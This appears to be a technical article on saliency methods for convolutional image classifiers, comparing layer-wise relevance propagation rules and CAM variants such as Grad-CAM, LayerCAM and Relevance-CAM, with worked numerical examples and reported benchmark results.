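In *Explaining the Decisions of Convolutional and Recurrent Neural Networks*, Samek, Arras and colleagues list conservation as one of three properties of a faithful explanation. The other two are that relevance should depend on how the model uses the particular input, and that its sign should distinguish evidence for the prediction from evidence against it.

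By this standard, the basic rule is the best choice for our neuron. Zeroing the first input lowers the output by 3, zeroing the second lowers it by 1, and zeroing the third raises it by 1, which matches the relevance exactly. The argument does not apply to a deep network, because using the basic rule in every layer often amounts to a method with well-known faults.

### When LRP is gradient times input

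That method is gradient times input. Ancona and colleagues prove that the two give the same map if all the nonlinearities are ReLUs, the denominators include the biases, and ε is small enough to neglect. The proof works backward from the output:

1. Suppose that neuron j has relevance aⱼ · ∂y/∂aⱼ, its activation times its gradient. This is true of the class score, whose gradient with respect to itself is 1.
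2. The basic rule sends input i the amount (aᵢ · wᵢⱼ / zⱼ) · aⱼ · ∂y/∂aⱼ.
3. An active ReLU passes its total on unchanged, so aⱼ = zⱼ. The two cancel, leaving aᵢ · wᵢⱼ · ∂y/∂aⱼ. An inactive ReLU sends nothing, and its gradient is zero.
4. Adding up these amounts over all the neurons that input i feeds gives aᵢ · ∂y/∂aᵢ, by the chain rule.

Input i now has the form assumed in step 1, so the argument repeats down to the pixels. *Understanding and Unifying Fourteen Attribution Methods with Taylor Interactions* (2023) reaches the same conclusion by comparing how the two methods divide up the effects of inputs that act together. The equivalence means that the map can be computed as gradient times input. *A Close Look at Decomposition-based XAI-Methods for Transformer Language Models* (2025) notes that this avoids division, and so removes the need for a stabiliser whose size is somewhat arbitrary.

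Step 3 works only if zⱼ includes the bias. The bias then absorbs a fraction bⱼ/zⱼ of the neuron's relevance. That share never reaches the pixels, so conservation fails. Leaving the bias out of the denominator restores conservation but breaks the equivalence. Sarpong and Commey state the equivalence for ReLU networks without biases, where the two treatments are identical.

The choice can change a map completely. For example, two ReLUs can compute the same function as the saturated neuron from the first section, whose class score stops rising at 6 once x reaches 1: h₁ = ReLU(x), h₂ = ReLU(x − 1) and y = 6h₁ − 6h₂. At x = 3, h₁ is 3, h₂ is 2 and y is 6.

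| | Relevance | Sent to x, bias in the denominator | Sent to x, bias left out |
|---|---|---|---|
| h₁ | 18 | 18 | 18 |
| h₂ | −12 | −18 | −12 |
| Sum | 6 | 0 | 6 |

If the denominator includes the bias, x gets zero, as it does from gradient times input, and the bias of −1 gets the whole score of 6. Leaving the bias out gives x all 6, which is the better answer here. But it can also give inputs relevance that is mostly due to the bias. If a neuron gets 0.1 from its inputs and 5 from its bias, the inputs have to share the relevance of the whole 5.1.

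For other nonlinearities, Ancona and colleagues show that LRP replaces the slope of the function with the ratio of its output to its input. At an input of 3, the tanh function, which levels off at 1, has a slope of about 0.01 but a ratio of about 0.33. LRP therefore still assigns relevance to a saturated tanh neuron when the gradient has almost vanished.

The ratio of output to input becomes very large near zero for activation functions that are not zero at zero. A sigmoid outputs about 0.5 for an input of 0.01, so the ratio is about 50, although the slope there is only about 0.25. Ancona and colleagues found that the epsilon rule produced meaningless maps for sigmoid networks, with the attribution concentrated on a few pixels.

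### Deep Taylor decomposition

Bach and colleagues chose their rules largely because they worked. Montavon and colleagues tried to derive rules from a mathematical principle, the Taylor expansion, which approximates a function by its slope at a reference point. If the reference is a root point x̃, where the function is zero, the function's value at x is approximately

f(x) ≈ Σᵢ (xᵢ − x̃ᵢ) · ∂f/∂xᵢ, with the slopes taken at x̃.

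Each term is the relevance of one input. Montavon and colleagues give the example of a photograph of a building, for which a good root point would be the same photograph with the building blurred. Only the building's pixels differ between the two, so only they get relevance.

Finding such a point for a whole network is hard. Samek and colleagues explain that a deep network has many root points, few of them meaningful, and that the network may behave erratically on images unlike its training data. Bach and colleagues note that a search close to the image can find a root point that looks identical to the image, which makes the map uninformative.

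Deep Taylor decomposition avoids the search by expanding one neuron at a time. An active ReLU neuron is linear in its inputs, so the expansion is exact and the relevance of input i is wᵢ · (xᵢ − x̃ᵢ). Only the root point x̃ is left to choose, and each choice produces a different rule. The next table shows the root point implied by the relevance each rule gives our neuron. It includes the w-squared rule, which shares relevance in proportion to the squared weights. Montavon and colleagues derive this rule by choosing the nearest root point.

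| Rule | Root point | Distance from (1, 1, 1) | Relevance |
|---|---|---|---|
| W-squared | (0.18, 0.73, 1.27) | 0.90 | 2.45, 0.27, 0.27 |
| Z-plus | (0.25, 0.25, 1) | 1.06 | 2.25, 0.75, 0 |
| Gamma (γ = 1) | (0.14, 0.14, 0.57) | 1.29 | 2.57, 0.86, −0.43 |
| Basic | (0, 0, 0) | 1.73 | 3, 1, −1 |
| Alpha-beta (α = 2, β = 1) | (−0.5, −0.5, −2) | 3.67 | 4.5, 1.5, −3 |

Montavon and colleagues recommend z-plus for layers whose inputs come from ReLUs and so cannot be negative. It finds its root point by lowering all the inputs with positive weights by the same proportion, here 75%, until the output reaches zero, while leaving the other inputs alone. If the bias is zero or negative, this always finds a root point without making any activation negative. The resulting relevance scores are never negative, and their total is conserved.

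This justifies z-plus only weakly. The w-squared rule uses the nearest root point in the table. That point has no negative activations, so it is also allowed, and using it gives the third input positive relevance. Montavon and colleagues acknowledge that z-plus does not use the nearest root point. They search only along one line because finding the nearest point within the allowed range can be hard.

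The w-squared rule is poorly suited to use between ReLU layers because it ignores the activations, so an inactive input with a large weight would receive relevance. This objection doesn't come from the Taylor expansion. Neither does the requirement that relevance be non-negative, which Montavon and colleagues say assumes a model without contradictory evidence.

The basic rule uses the origin as its root point. Samek and colleagues object to an equivalent choice for whole ReLU networks because that point is far from the actual image and produces spurious negative relevance. The alpha-beta root point in the table requires negative activations, which a ReLU cannot produce, so deep Taylor decomposition does not explain the general alpha-beta rule. *Playing the Network Backward* (2026) derives that rule from a two-player game instead.

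In a network with several layers, a neuron's relevance also depends on the layers above it, and the exact function may be unknown. Montavon and colleagues therefore assume that the function has the same simple form as in a network with one hidden layer. The justification for using z-plus in a deep network also depends on this assumption.

They first tested the approach on a network with 400 hidden neurons. Each image showed two handwritten digits side by side, and the network had to output 100 if one of them was between 0 and 3. A Taylor expansion of the whole network at a nearby root point lost much of the relevance, while deep Taylor decomposition conserved it, as the theory predicts. The maps placed most of the relevance on the correct digit. Unlike most large classifiers, this network met the conditions of the proofs, because it had a single hidden layer and no positive biases.

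Deep Taylor decomposition also supplies a rule for the pixel layer, where z-plus doesn't fit because pixel values can be negative after preprocessing. If pixel i can range from lᵢ to hᵢ, the fraction it receives is

(xᵢwᵢⱼ − lᵢwᵢⱼ⁺ − hᵢwᵢⱼ⁻) / Σₖ (xₖwₖⱼ − lₖwₖⱼ⁺ − hₖwₖⱼ⁻).

The numerator is the size of the weight times the pixel's distance from the value that would contribute least to the neuron's output, which is the lowest possible value for a positive weight and the highest for a negative one. Suppose pixels range from −1 to 1, and a neuron has weights of 2 and −1 on pixels with values 0 and −0.5, so its output is 0.5. The numerators are 2 and 1.5, so the first pixel gets 57% of the relevance and the second gets 43%. Under the basic rule, the first pixel would get nothing because its value is zero.

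The pixel-layer rule can therefore assign relevance to a black cat even when zero encodes black, whereas gradient times input gives every black pixel a score of zero. The rule can also count empty areas as evidence. Bach and colleagues give the example of a handwritten 1, which is recognisable partly because it lacks the horizontal bar that would make it a 7.

### Different rules at different depths

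Early work applied one rule throughout the network. Kohlbrenner, Bauer and colleagues (2019), in *Towards Best Practice in Explaining Neural Network Decisions with LRP*, describe how practice moved towards composites, which use different rules at different depths. A typical composite has three parts:

- The fully connected layers near the output use the epsilon rule with a small ε, or the basic rule.
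- The convolutional layers use the alpha-beta rule, usually with α = 1 or α = 2.
- The layer next to the pixels uses the pixel-layer rule or the flat rule, which divides a neuron's relevance equally among its inputs.

The basic rule works poorly in the convolutional layers of deep networks because of gradient shattering. As networks get deeper, their gradients vary more erratically with the input, so maps based on them look like noise. The basic rule is affected because it is equivalent to gradient times input in ReLU networks. The alpha-beta rule avoids this problem and produces smoother maps.

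The alpha-beta rule also causes problems near the output. Kohlbrenner and colleagues point out that it assumes positive activations, whereas a class score can be negative. Suppose three inputs of 1 have weights of 1, 1 and −3, for a score of −1. Z-plus gives them −0.5, −0.5 and 0, so the two inputs that support the class appear to count against it, and the one that does count against it gets nothing. The basic rule gives 1, 1 and −3. The problem with z-plus matters most in maps of a class that the network rejected.

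A second reason to keep a signed rule at the top is that evidence against a class helps distinguish it from others. Kohlbrenner and colleagues show a photograph of a Bernese mountain dog and a tiger cat. When they applied the alpha-beta rule with α = 1 throughout VGG-16, the maps for the two classes were nearly the same. With the composites, each class's relevance fell mainly on the right animal.

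The flat rule suits the bottom of the network because it spreads relevance over a neuron's receptive field without adding detail. In a fully connected layer it would give every input the same relevance, so Kohlbrenner and colleagues rule it out there. Using it in more of the lower layers makes the map coarser. When the rule is used throughout the convolutional part of VGG-16, the map closely resembles one from CAM, but the rule spreads relevance through the filters instead of interpolating, and the map can show negative values.

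To test whether composites improve on a single rule, Kohlbrenner and colleagues used photographs with boxes drawn around the objects:

| | ImageNet | PASCAL VOC 2007 |
|---|---|---|
| Network | VGG-16 | CaffeNet |
| Images | 50,000 | About 10,000 |
| Maps measured | One per image | About 15,000, one for each class present in an image |

They compared composites with the basic rule and with the alpha-beta rule at α = 1 and α = 2, each applied throughout the network. They also tested guided backpropagation on both datasets. For each map they measured μ, the fraction of positive relevance that falls inside the box, and a weighted version that divides μ by the fraction of the image the box covers. If a box covers a quarter of the image and contains 60% of the positive relevance, μ is 0.6 and the weighted value is 2.4. For a map with positive relevance spread evenly over the image, μ would be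 0.25 and the weighted value would be 1.

Kohlbrenner and colleagues checked whether the networks relied on the objects by covering either the object or the background with the average colour. On both datasets, covering the object lowered the class score more than covering the background did, most clearly when the object was small.

They conclude that composites locate objects better, distinguish classes better and represent the model's reasoning better than a single rule does. The test directly supports the first claim. It also gives some support to the second, because many PASCAL VOC images contain several classes and a map that ignores the class will put relevance in the wrong box. The third claim is less secure, because the occlusion check shows only that the object matters more than the background on average, not that each photograph's relevance belongs inside the box, and because μ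 ignores negative relevance.

Composite maps also lack a clear meaning. A map made with the basic rule throughout a ReLU network is noisy, but it exactly equals gradient times input. No formula that simple describes a composite map, and researchers can adjust the rules until the map looks right, so they need to report their settings with it. For example, *Resolving challenges in deep learning-based analyses of histopathological images using explanation methods*, a study of tissue images, specifies ε = 1 for the classification layer and the alpha-beta rule for the convolutional layers.

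### Contrastive LRP

LRP maps can barely change from one class to another. Contrastive LRP, a variant by Gu and colleagues, addresses this by subtracting what the classes have in common. One version computes a map for the chosen class and a second map that starts with the same total relevance, spread evenly over all the other classes. It then subtracts the second map from the first and sets negative values to zero.

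Suppose that "cat" has a score of 10 in a photograph of a cat and a dog on grass.

| | Cat's face | Dog's face | Grass | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Map for "cat" | 4.6 | 3.4 | 2 | 10 |
| Map for the other classes | 3.4 | 4.6 | 2 | 10 |
| Difference | 1.2 | −1.2 | 0 | 0 |

The first map marks both animals, but the cat slightly more strongly. Subtracting the second map and removing negative values leaves only the cat's face. The same difference can be computed in one backward pass by starting with 10 at "cat" and −10 spread over the other classes, because each LRP rule multiplies relevance by fixed fractions for a given image.

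The contrastive map shows what favours "cat" over the other classes, whereas ordinary LRP divides up the score for "cat" itself. The first map assigns a fifth of the cat's score to the grass, but the contrastive map leaves the grass blank because it supports all the classes equally. Before the negative values are dropped, the contrastive map sums to zero instead of the class score, so contrastive LRP loses the scale that conservation provides.

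The result also depends on which classes are compared. With 1,000 classes, "dog" supplies only 1/999 of the relevance in the second map, so subtracting a map for "dog" alone could give a different result. If the two original maps are almost identical, their difference is small, and rescaling it for display enlarges any noise along with the signal. Subtraction also cannot recover class information that the rules lost during the backward pass. That loss can be severe with z-plus, whose maps for different classes tend to converge as they pass through more layers, so using a signed rule near the output is safer.

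## Maps from shallow and intermediate layers: fine detail against class information

Grad-CAM can also show finer detail if it uses a layer before the last convolutional one. In ResNet-50, a map from the first stage has 3,136 cells, while one from the last stage has 49. The first-stage map is fine enough to follow the edge of an ear.

Grad-CAM maps get worse as the grid gets finer, as Selvaraju and colleagues also found. In *Rethinking Class Activation Maps for Segmentation*, Dong, Jiang and colleagues (2023) turned Grad-CAM maps from VGG-16 into outlines of the objects in PASCAL VOC photographs. Maps from the last of the network's five stages had a mean intersection over union of 25.3% with the hand-drawn outlines, compared with 14.0% for the fourth stage and 10.1% for the first.

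In a picture of a dog beside a fence, a shallow channel that responds to vertical edges marks the dog's outline to within a few pixels, but it marks the fence posts just as sharply. Pictures of any class contain such edges, and only later layers combine them into features specific to dogs. A deep channel that responds to dogs' heads stays near zero on the fence, so it separates the dog from the fence, but only on a coarse grid.

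### One weight for a whole channel

Suppose a shallow layer has two channels, each with four cells that lie on a dog's ear, its flank, a fence and some grass. We take the gradients of the "dog" score.

| | Ear | Flank | Fence | Grass |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Channel 1, activation | 4 | 1 | 4 | 0 |
| Channel 1, gradient | 1 | 1 | −1 | −1 |
| Channel 2, activation | 1 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Channel 2, gradient | 1 | 1 | 1 | −1 |
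| Grad-CAM | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| HiResCAM, before the ReLU | 5 | 3 | −3 | −1 |
| LayerCAM | 5 | 3 | 1 | 0 |

Channel 1 responds to edges. An edge on the ear raises the class score and one on the fence lowers it, so the gradients average to zero and Grad-CAM drops the channel. In the earlier two-channel example, the average had the wrong sign for one cell, but here it gives no information about any cell. Such cancellation is more likely in shallow layers, because the effect of an edge on the class score depends on what surrounds it. It cannot happen in the last stage of ResNet-50, where a channel has the same gradient in every cell.

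The ear and the fence have the same activations in both channels, 4 and 1, so any method with one weight per channel must give them the same value, whatever the weights are. Qiu, Jin and Zhang (2023) make this objection to using such methods in shallow layers, where a single feature map can be active on both the object and its surroundings (*Empowering CAM-Based Methods with Capability to Generate Fine-Grained and High-Faithfulness Explanations*).

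### Shattered gradients

Gradients in shallow layers are also noisy. A gradient travels back from the output through every ReLU in between, and each inactive ReLU blocks it. A small change in the image switches some ReLUs on or off, and the effect on the gradient grows with the number of layers. Balduzzi, Frean and colleagues (2017), in *The Shattered Gradients Problem*, found that in deep ReLU networks the gradients for neighbouring inputs can become almost unrelated.

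Their simplest experiment used networks that map one number to another, with 200 neurons per hidden layer and random weights. They computed the gradient at 256 evenly spaced inputs between −2 and 2. Neighbouring inputs had similar gradients when the network had one hidden layer, but with 24 layers a plot of the gradients looked like white noise, in which no value predicts the next.

A gradient is a sum over all the paths from a neuron to the output, and a path contributes only if every neuron along it is active. Suppose each input activates half the neurons in each layer, and any two inputs have a quarter of the neurons active in common. Half the neurons active for one input are therefore also active for the other. After L layers, the two inputs share a fraction 1/2ᴸ of their active paths. With random weights, this fraction is also the correlation between their gradients, which is about 0.001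 for ten layers.

Residual connections slow the decline in correlation to (3/4)ᴸ, or about 0.06 for ten layers. Adding batch normalisation, which standardises a neuron's values across a batch of images, slows it much more. The correlation then falls roughly as 1/√L and is still about 0.1 after 100 layers.

The proof covers untrained, fully connected networks, and Balduzzi and colleagues expect training to reduce the shattering. The proof also compares gradients for two inputs, while Grad-CAM averages gradients over the cells of one image. The two problems are related because different cells affect the output through different sets of active neurons, but the theorem doesn't establish how noisy a trained network's channel weights are.

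*Towards Better Explanations* (2021) introduced LIFT-CAM, a method that approximates a channel's Shapley value. The paper's supplement compares LIFT-CAM's weights with more thorough Shapley estimates in three successive layers of VGG-16. Their cosine similarity, which is 1 when two sets of weights have the same proportions, was 0.98 in the last convolutional layer, 0.92 in the layer before it and 0.88 one layer earlier. All three layers have a 14 by 14 grid, so a finer grid cannot explain the decline. The likelier cause is the growing number of nonlinear steps between the layer and the score.

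### LayerCAM

In 2021, Jiang, Zhang and colleagues, in *LayerCAM*, replaced the single weight per channel with a weight for each place. The weight is the gradient in that cell if it is positive, and zero otherwise:

M(i, j) = ReLU(Σₖ ReLU(∂y/∂Aₖ(i, j)) · Aₖ(i, j)).

The outer ReLU has no effect if the activations are already non-negative. Like Grad-CAM, the method needs only one forward and one backward pass. Jiang and colleagues wanted to locate and outline objects using a classifier trained only on class labels, and the last layer's grid is too coarse for that.

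In the table above, LayerCAM keeps channel 1 and separates the ear from the fence, which a single weight per channel could not do. Unlike HiResCAM, it drops negative gradients before adding up the channels. HiResCAM gives the fence −4 + 1 = −3, but LayerCAM drops the −4 and gives it 1. LayerCAM's map therefore marks the fence as weak evidence for "dog", although the fence's net effect is against that class.

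A layer typically has hundreds of channels, and an active cell almost always has a positive gradient in some of them. The background of a LayerCAM map is therefore rarely blank, which may explain some of the noise that other researchers see in it. But if the gradients are noisy, a HiResCAM total is a small difference between large positive and negative sums, and leaving out the negative part, as LayerCAM does, may make the map steadier. This tradeoff is reasonable for finding objects, but less so for explaining a score.

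### Relevance-CAM

Lee, Kim and colleagues, in *Relevance-CAM*, also published in 2021, kept one weight per channel and stopped using gradients to compute it. Their method works as follows:

1. Start contrastive LRP at the output, with relevance y for the chosen class and −y/(N − 1) for each of the other N − 1 classes.
2. Pass the relevance back with the z-plus rule, stopping at the chosen layer, where each activation Aₖ(i, j) has relevance Rₖ(i, j).
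3. Add up each channel's relevance to get its weight, αₖ = Σᵢⱼ Rₖ(i, j).
4. Add up the weighted feature maps, M(i, j) = Σₖ αₖ · Aₖ(i, j).

Relevance-CAM's weights should be steadier than Grad-CAM's average gradients because the z-plus rule divides relevance in proportion to positive contributions, so a neuron's shares cannot flip sign when the image changes slightly. Lee and colleagues compared the two methods' weights on a photograph of a tench, a fish. In the last stage, the three channels with the largest weights highlighted the fish under both methods. One stage earlier, Grad-CAM's weights were noisy and nearly equal across channels, and its top channels missed the fish. Relevance-CAM still gave a few channels most of the weight, and its top three highlighted the fish.

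Relevance-CAM counts activations twice, so its map is not an attribution. Suppose two channels have the same connection to the class and each is active in one cell, with activations of 1 and 2. Ignoring the contrastive step, their relevances are in the ratio 1 to 2. Step 4 multiplies by the activations again, so the map's values are in the ratio 1 to 4, where CAM's would be 1 to 2. Relevance-CAM can therefore exaggerate strong features even in the last layer of ResNet-50, where CAM divides the score exactly.

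Lee and colleagues tested the maps on 2,000 ImageNet images. For each image, they kept the half of the pixels with the highest map values and measured how far the network's probability for the class fell. A fall from 0.8 to 0.6 counted as a 25% drop, and a rise counted as zero. The table gives the average percentage drop, where lower is better.

| | ResNet-50, stage 2 | ResNet-50, stage 4 | VGG-16, third pooling layer | VGG-16, last pooling layer |
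|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | 74.91 | 23.13 | 85.43 | 23.15 |
| Grad-CAM++ | 71.15 | 22.03 | 86.77 | 22.98 |
| Score-CAM | 56.59 | 21.89 | 76.11 | 21.22 |
| Relevance-CAM | 39.02 | 21.53 | 72.25 | 22.42 |

At the end of either network, the choice of method makes little difference. At stage 2 of ResNet-50, Relevance-CAM's drop is about half of Grad-CAM's. It is still nearly twice as large at stage 2 (39.02) as at stage 4 (21.53), although Lee and colleagues say the two results do not differ much. Part of this difference may come from the test itself, since a speckled map keeps scattered pixels and produces an image unlike any photograph.

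The loss is smaller when the maps are used only to locate the object. Lee and colleagues also measured the intersection over union between maps from ResNet-50 and boxes around the objects. Relevance-CAM scored 0.34 at stage 4 and 0.30 at stage 1, while Grad-CAM fell from 0.34 to 0.12.

These results also show that shattered gradients are only part of the problem. Balduzzi and colleagues predict a slow decline for networks with both residual connections and batch normalisation. ResNet-50 has both, but Grad-CAM still does very badly at its stage 2. Score-CAM uses no gradients, yet its drop rises from 22% to 57%. In a supplement, Lee and colleagues suggest that this is because Score-CAM tests each channel separately from the layer's other activations. A mask made from one edge channel reveals fragments of everything in the picture, so we learn little about the channel from the network's response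 to it. Score-CAM is also far slower than Relevance-CAM, taking 16.67 seconds per map in the last layer of ResNet-50 against 0.031 seconds.

### What a shallow layer contains

Even Relevance-CAM has a drop of 72.25% at the third pooling layer of VGG-16. Lee and colleagues attribute this to the network itself, because they think the intermediate layers of VGG-16, unlike those of ResNet-50, mostly do not extract class-specific features.

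Relevance-CAM uses LRP only to weight whole channels, so it cannot move evidence from one place to another. If every channel in a layer responded equally to a dog's ear and a fence, no weights could produce a map of the dog alone. So when Relevance-CAM separates two objects, the layer must have channels that respond to them differently. In one photograph, it separated a zebra from an elephant even at stage 1 of ResNet-50.

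But this doesn't show that the layer has a zebra detector. The weights are new for every image, and a channel that responds to stripes is enough to tell this zebra from this elephant. A photograph of a magpie on a rod suggests the same. Maps from stages 3 and 4 marked only the bird, while the map from stage 1 marked the rod as clearly as the bird. Lee and colleagues think the shallow layer treats the rod as part of the class because magpies in ImageNet often sit on branches. A simpler explanation seems to be that the shallow channels respond to contrasts of dark and light, which the bird and the rod both have.

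The comparison of the two networks also depends on whether "shallow" refers to grid size or to the number of layers. Both maps have a 28 by 28 grid, but ResNet-50 reaches that grid after 22 convolutional layers and VGG-16 after 7. Based on the filter sizes, the receptive fields are 99 and 44 pixels wide, so a cell in ResNet-50's map can draw on about five times the image area. ResNet-50's advantage may come from its extra layers and larger receptive field as much as from its residual connections.

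Good maps from that VGG-16 layer are still possible. Qiu and colleagues ran a similar test on the same layer, filling in the removed half of each image with blurred pixels. The drop was 72.89% for Grad-CAM and 51.24% for Score-CAM, but only 27.32% for LayerCAM. LayerCAM succeeds there because its weights vary by position. Each weight is a gradient passed back through the later layers, so those layers determine which edges count, while the shallow layer supplies the finer grid.

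A LayerCAM map from a shallow layer is therefore poor evidence of what that layer has learned. Relevance-CAM is better for this purpose because it combines only the layer's own feature maps, which Lee and colleagues describe as an advantage of CAM methods generally. To explain a decision, however, it makes sense to use what the later layers contribute.

### Combining several layers

A method can fuse maps from several layers instead of choosing one. The fused map should take class information from the deep layers and detail from the shallow ones.

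FullGrad (2019) fills the gap that biases leave between gradient times input and the class score of a ReLU network. Each bias times its own gradient supplies exactly the missing amount. In the earlier example, y = 2·ReLU(x₁ − x₂ − 1) at x₁ = 3 and x₂ = 1, the inputs get 6 and −2 and the bias gets −2, which adds up to the score of 2. A convolutional layer uses a channel's bias in every cell, so these products form a map for each channel. In the form that Dong and colleagues give, FullGrad adds up the maps of all channels k in all layers l:

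M = x · ∂y/∂x + Σₗ Σₖ ψ(bₖₗ · ∂y/∂bₖₗ).

The function ψ takes absolute values, rescales the map to run from 0 to 1 and enlarges it. The resulting map no longer adds up to the score, and evidence against the class looks the same as evidence for it. In Dong and colleagues' test of object outlines, FullGrad reached 28.2% and Grad-CAM reached 25.3%.

Shi, Khademi and colleagues (2020), in *Zoom-CAM*, multiply each activation by its own gradient, much as HiResCAM does, in all 13 convolutional layers of VGG-16. They rescale each layer's map to run from 0 to 1 (N), enlarge the coarser map (U) and keep the larger value at each place:

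M = max(N(M_shallow), U(N(M_deep))).

In the same ImageNet test, Zoom-CAM had a localisation error of 59.11%, compared with 61.95% for Grad-CAM. Shi and colleagues also tested the layers one at a time and found that the last layer contributed most.

LayerCAM also takes the maximum, but it first strengthens the maps from shallow stages, whose values tend to be small. It replaces M with tanh(γ · M / max M), usually with γ = 2. A value at a quarter of the map's maximum becomes 0.46 and the maximum becomes 0.96, so weak responses increase the most in proportion to their size.

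Englebert, Cornu and De Vleeschouwer (2022), in *Poly-CAM*, multiply instead. Their method begins with an ordinary CAM-style map P from the last layer and works back toward the input, using

P_l = LNorm(M_l) · U(P_{l+1}).

Here M_l is the weighted sum of the feature maps in layer l. LNorm divides each value by the mean of its block, the group of cells that share one cell in the next coarser map. The channel weights come from masking the image, as in Score-CAM. One version measures how much the probability rises when the mask keeps only the regions a channel marks, another measures how much it falls when the mask hides those regions, and a third combines the two.

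An example shows why the operation matters. One coarse cell lies on a dog and another on a fence, and each covers four cells of a shallower layer. For simplicity, the coarse values are enlarged without smoothing.

| | Dog | Fence |
|---|---|---|
| Deep map, enlarged | 8, 8, 8, 8 | 0, 0, 0, 0 |
| Shallow map | 3, 1, 0, 0 | 12, 4, 0, 0 |
| Maximum after rescaling (Zoom-CAM) | 1, 1, 1, 1 | 1, 0.33, 0, 0 |
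| Product after LNorm (Poly-CAM) | 24, 8, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0, 0 |

Taking the maximum of the maps leaves the dog a uniform block and makes one fence cell as bright as the dog, because a maximum keeps whatever is bright in any layer. Multiplying the maps sharpens the dog and leaves the fence blank. The example is unfavorable to Zoom-CAM, whose gradients would normally weaken the fence before the maps are combined. Wei, Wang and colleagues (2021) also multiply shallow and deep feature maps in *Shallow Feature Matters for Weakly Supervised Object Localization*, because background noise obscures the shallow features in ordinary fusion.

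Because the maps are multiplied, a shallow layer can't restore anything that the deep map missed. LNorm also keeps each block's average at the coarse cell's value, here 8, so the evidence must be placed somewhere inside the block. If the shallow map is brightest on the dog's collar, the collar gets most of the credit, whether or not the network used it. Poly-CAM is also slow, because the combined version needs two forward passes per channel, and the five layers that Englebert and colleagues use in ResNet-50 have 3,904 channels in total.

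FG-CAM, the method of Qiu and colleagues, doesn't compute separate maps for the shallow layers. It works in three steps:

1. Multiply each feature map in the last convolutional layer by its weight from Grad-CAM or another CAM method, without adding up the channels.
2. Carry these values back to the chosen layer with the z-plus rule, or down to the pixels with the pixel-layer rule at the end.
3. Add up the channels there and replace negative totals with zero.

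FG-CAM is LRP with a different starting point. In ResNet-50, the products in step 1 equal the relevance that LRP's basic rule would assign to the last stage (with the bias in the denominator). FG-CAM with Grad-CAM weights therefore amounts to an LRP composite that uses the basic rule at the top and the z-plus rule below.

On VGG-16, keeping the best half of the pixels gave an average drop of 16.81% for FG-CAM with Grad-CAM weights, against 25.48% for LRP and 30.64% for contrastive LRP. Qiu and colleagues present this as a clear win over LRP, but their LRP maps use z-plus in every layer above the pixels, which Kohlbrenner and colleagues had already found to make maps for different classes harder to tell apart. The result is therefore stronger evidence for using signed weights near the output than for a general weakness in LRP.

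### When fusion helps

Dong and colleagues tested whether adding layers improves a map at all. These are the mean intersections over union on PASCAL VOC, in per cent:

| | Last stage only | All five stages combined |
|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | 25.31 | 21.57 |
| Grad-CAM, positive gradients only | 26.23 | 26.87 |
| LayerCAM | 26.14 | 30.83 |

Adding the shallow stages made plain Grad-CAM worse. Setting negative gradients to zero before averaging prevented this, and removing the smallest fifth of the positive gradients as well raised the score to 28.34%. Fusion helps only if the shallow maps have enough class information of their own, and LayerCAM's shallow maps have the most here. The ranking can change with the images, though. On photographs of defective industrial surfaces, the corrected Grad-CAM map scored higher than the fused LayerCAM map, at 35.37% against 28.92%.

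More recent methods focus on how much weight to give each layer. Wall, Wang and colleagues (2025) argue that FullGrad's plain sum lets deep layers dominate. *Winsor-CAM*, their method, computes a Grad-CAM map for every convolutional layer and scores each layer's importance from its channel weights. It then clips the scores at a percentile that the user chooses and weights the maps by the clipped scores. If four layers score 1, 2, 3 and 20, clipping at 3 turns the 20 into a 3, so the fourth layer counts no more than the third. Raising the percentile shifts the emphasis from edges and textures in early layers to whole objects.

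With the network DenseNet-121 on part of PASCAL VOC 2012, Winsor-CAM reached an intersection over union of 46.8%, against 39.0% for Grad-CAM. The 46.8% is an upper bound, because Wall and colleagues picked the best percentile for each image by comparing the map with the hand-drawn outline. They describe this as simulating an expert who tunes the map, but an expert would have no such outline and might tune the map until it showed what they expected. Even with its worst fixed percentile, Winsor-CAM beat FullGrad on every measure, which is stronger evidence for the method.

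*Combi-CAM* (2026) combines Grad-CAM maps from all 32 blocks of EfficientNet-B4 in a network that predicts where a photograph was taken. Maps from the middle blocks were often sharper, and those from deep blocks covered more of the scene. A plain sum of Grad-CAM maps did badly on VGG-16, so it would be worth checking whether this combination beats the last block alone.

### Is a sharper map a better explanation?

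A fused map can look precise just because the photograph has sharp edges. Multiplying a coarse map by any edge detector's output would have the same effect. Guided Grad-CAM, which uses a similar multiplication, produces crisp maps even from networks with random weights. The extra detail improves the explanation only if it reflects what the network used.

Englebert and colleagues compared several methods on 2,000 ImageNet images using the deletion and insertion metrics. Deletion blurs the pixels from highest to lowest map value and averages the class probability as it goes, so a lower average is better. Insertion starts from a blurred image and restores the pixels in the same order, so a higher average is better.

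| | VGG-16, insertion | VGG-16, deletion | ResNet-50, insertion | ResNet-50, deletion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | 0.58 | 0.18 | 0.65 | 0.31 |
| Zoom-CAM | 0.60 | 0.14 | 0.66 | 0.29 |
| LayerCAM, fused | 0.58 | 0.14 | 0.65 | 0.30 |
| Poly-CAM, combined weights | 0.61 | 0.15 | 0.67 | 0.28 |

The gains are small given how different the maps look. On ResNet-50, the fused LayerCAM map scores almost the same as a 7 by 7 Grad-CAM map. On VGG-16, it beats Grad-CAM only on deletion. Englebert and colleagues note that gradient maps of the pixels also do well on deletion but very poorly on insertion, so a low deletion score is weak evidence by itself. Poly-CAM improves on both measures, though by no more than 0.03 in any column.

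Qiu and colleagues made maps of the same images at several resolutions, which allows a more direct test. The scores below are insertion minus deletion on VGG-16, so higher is better.

| | 14 × 14 | 28 × 28 | 56 × 56 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | 0.29 | 0.11 | 0.06 |
| LayerCAM | 0.47 | 0.45 | 0.43 |
| FG-CAM with Grad-CAM weights | 0.51 | 0.50 | 0.49 |

Qiu and colleagues stress that FG-CAM's score barely drops as the grid gets finer, which is a real achievement compared with Grad-CAM. But the finest map has 16 times as many cells as the coarsest and still scores slightly lower, and extending the map to the pixels only raises the score to 0.52. Either the added detail has little to do with the decision, or the insertion and deletion tests are not sensitive enough to detect its effect.

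A cleaner map is not necessarily more faithful either. Qiu and colleagues made a version of FG-CAM that keeps only the largest tenth of the weighted feature maps' singular values (the strongest patterns across the channels) before carrying the maps back. At 56 by 56, this raised the share of the map inside the object's box from 51% to 65%, but lowered the score for insertion minus deletion from 0.494 to 0.486. A person would probably prefer the simplified map, but these scores are not evidence that it better reflects what the network used.

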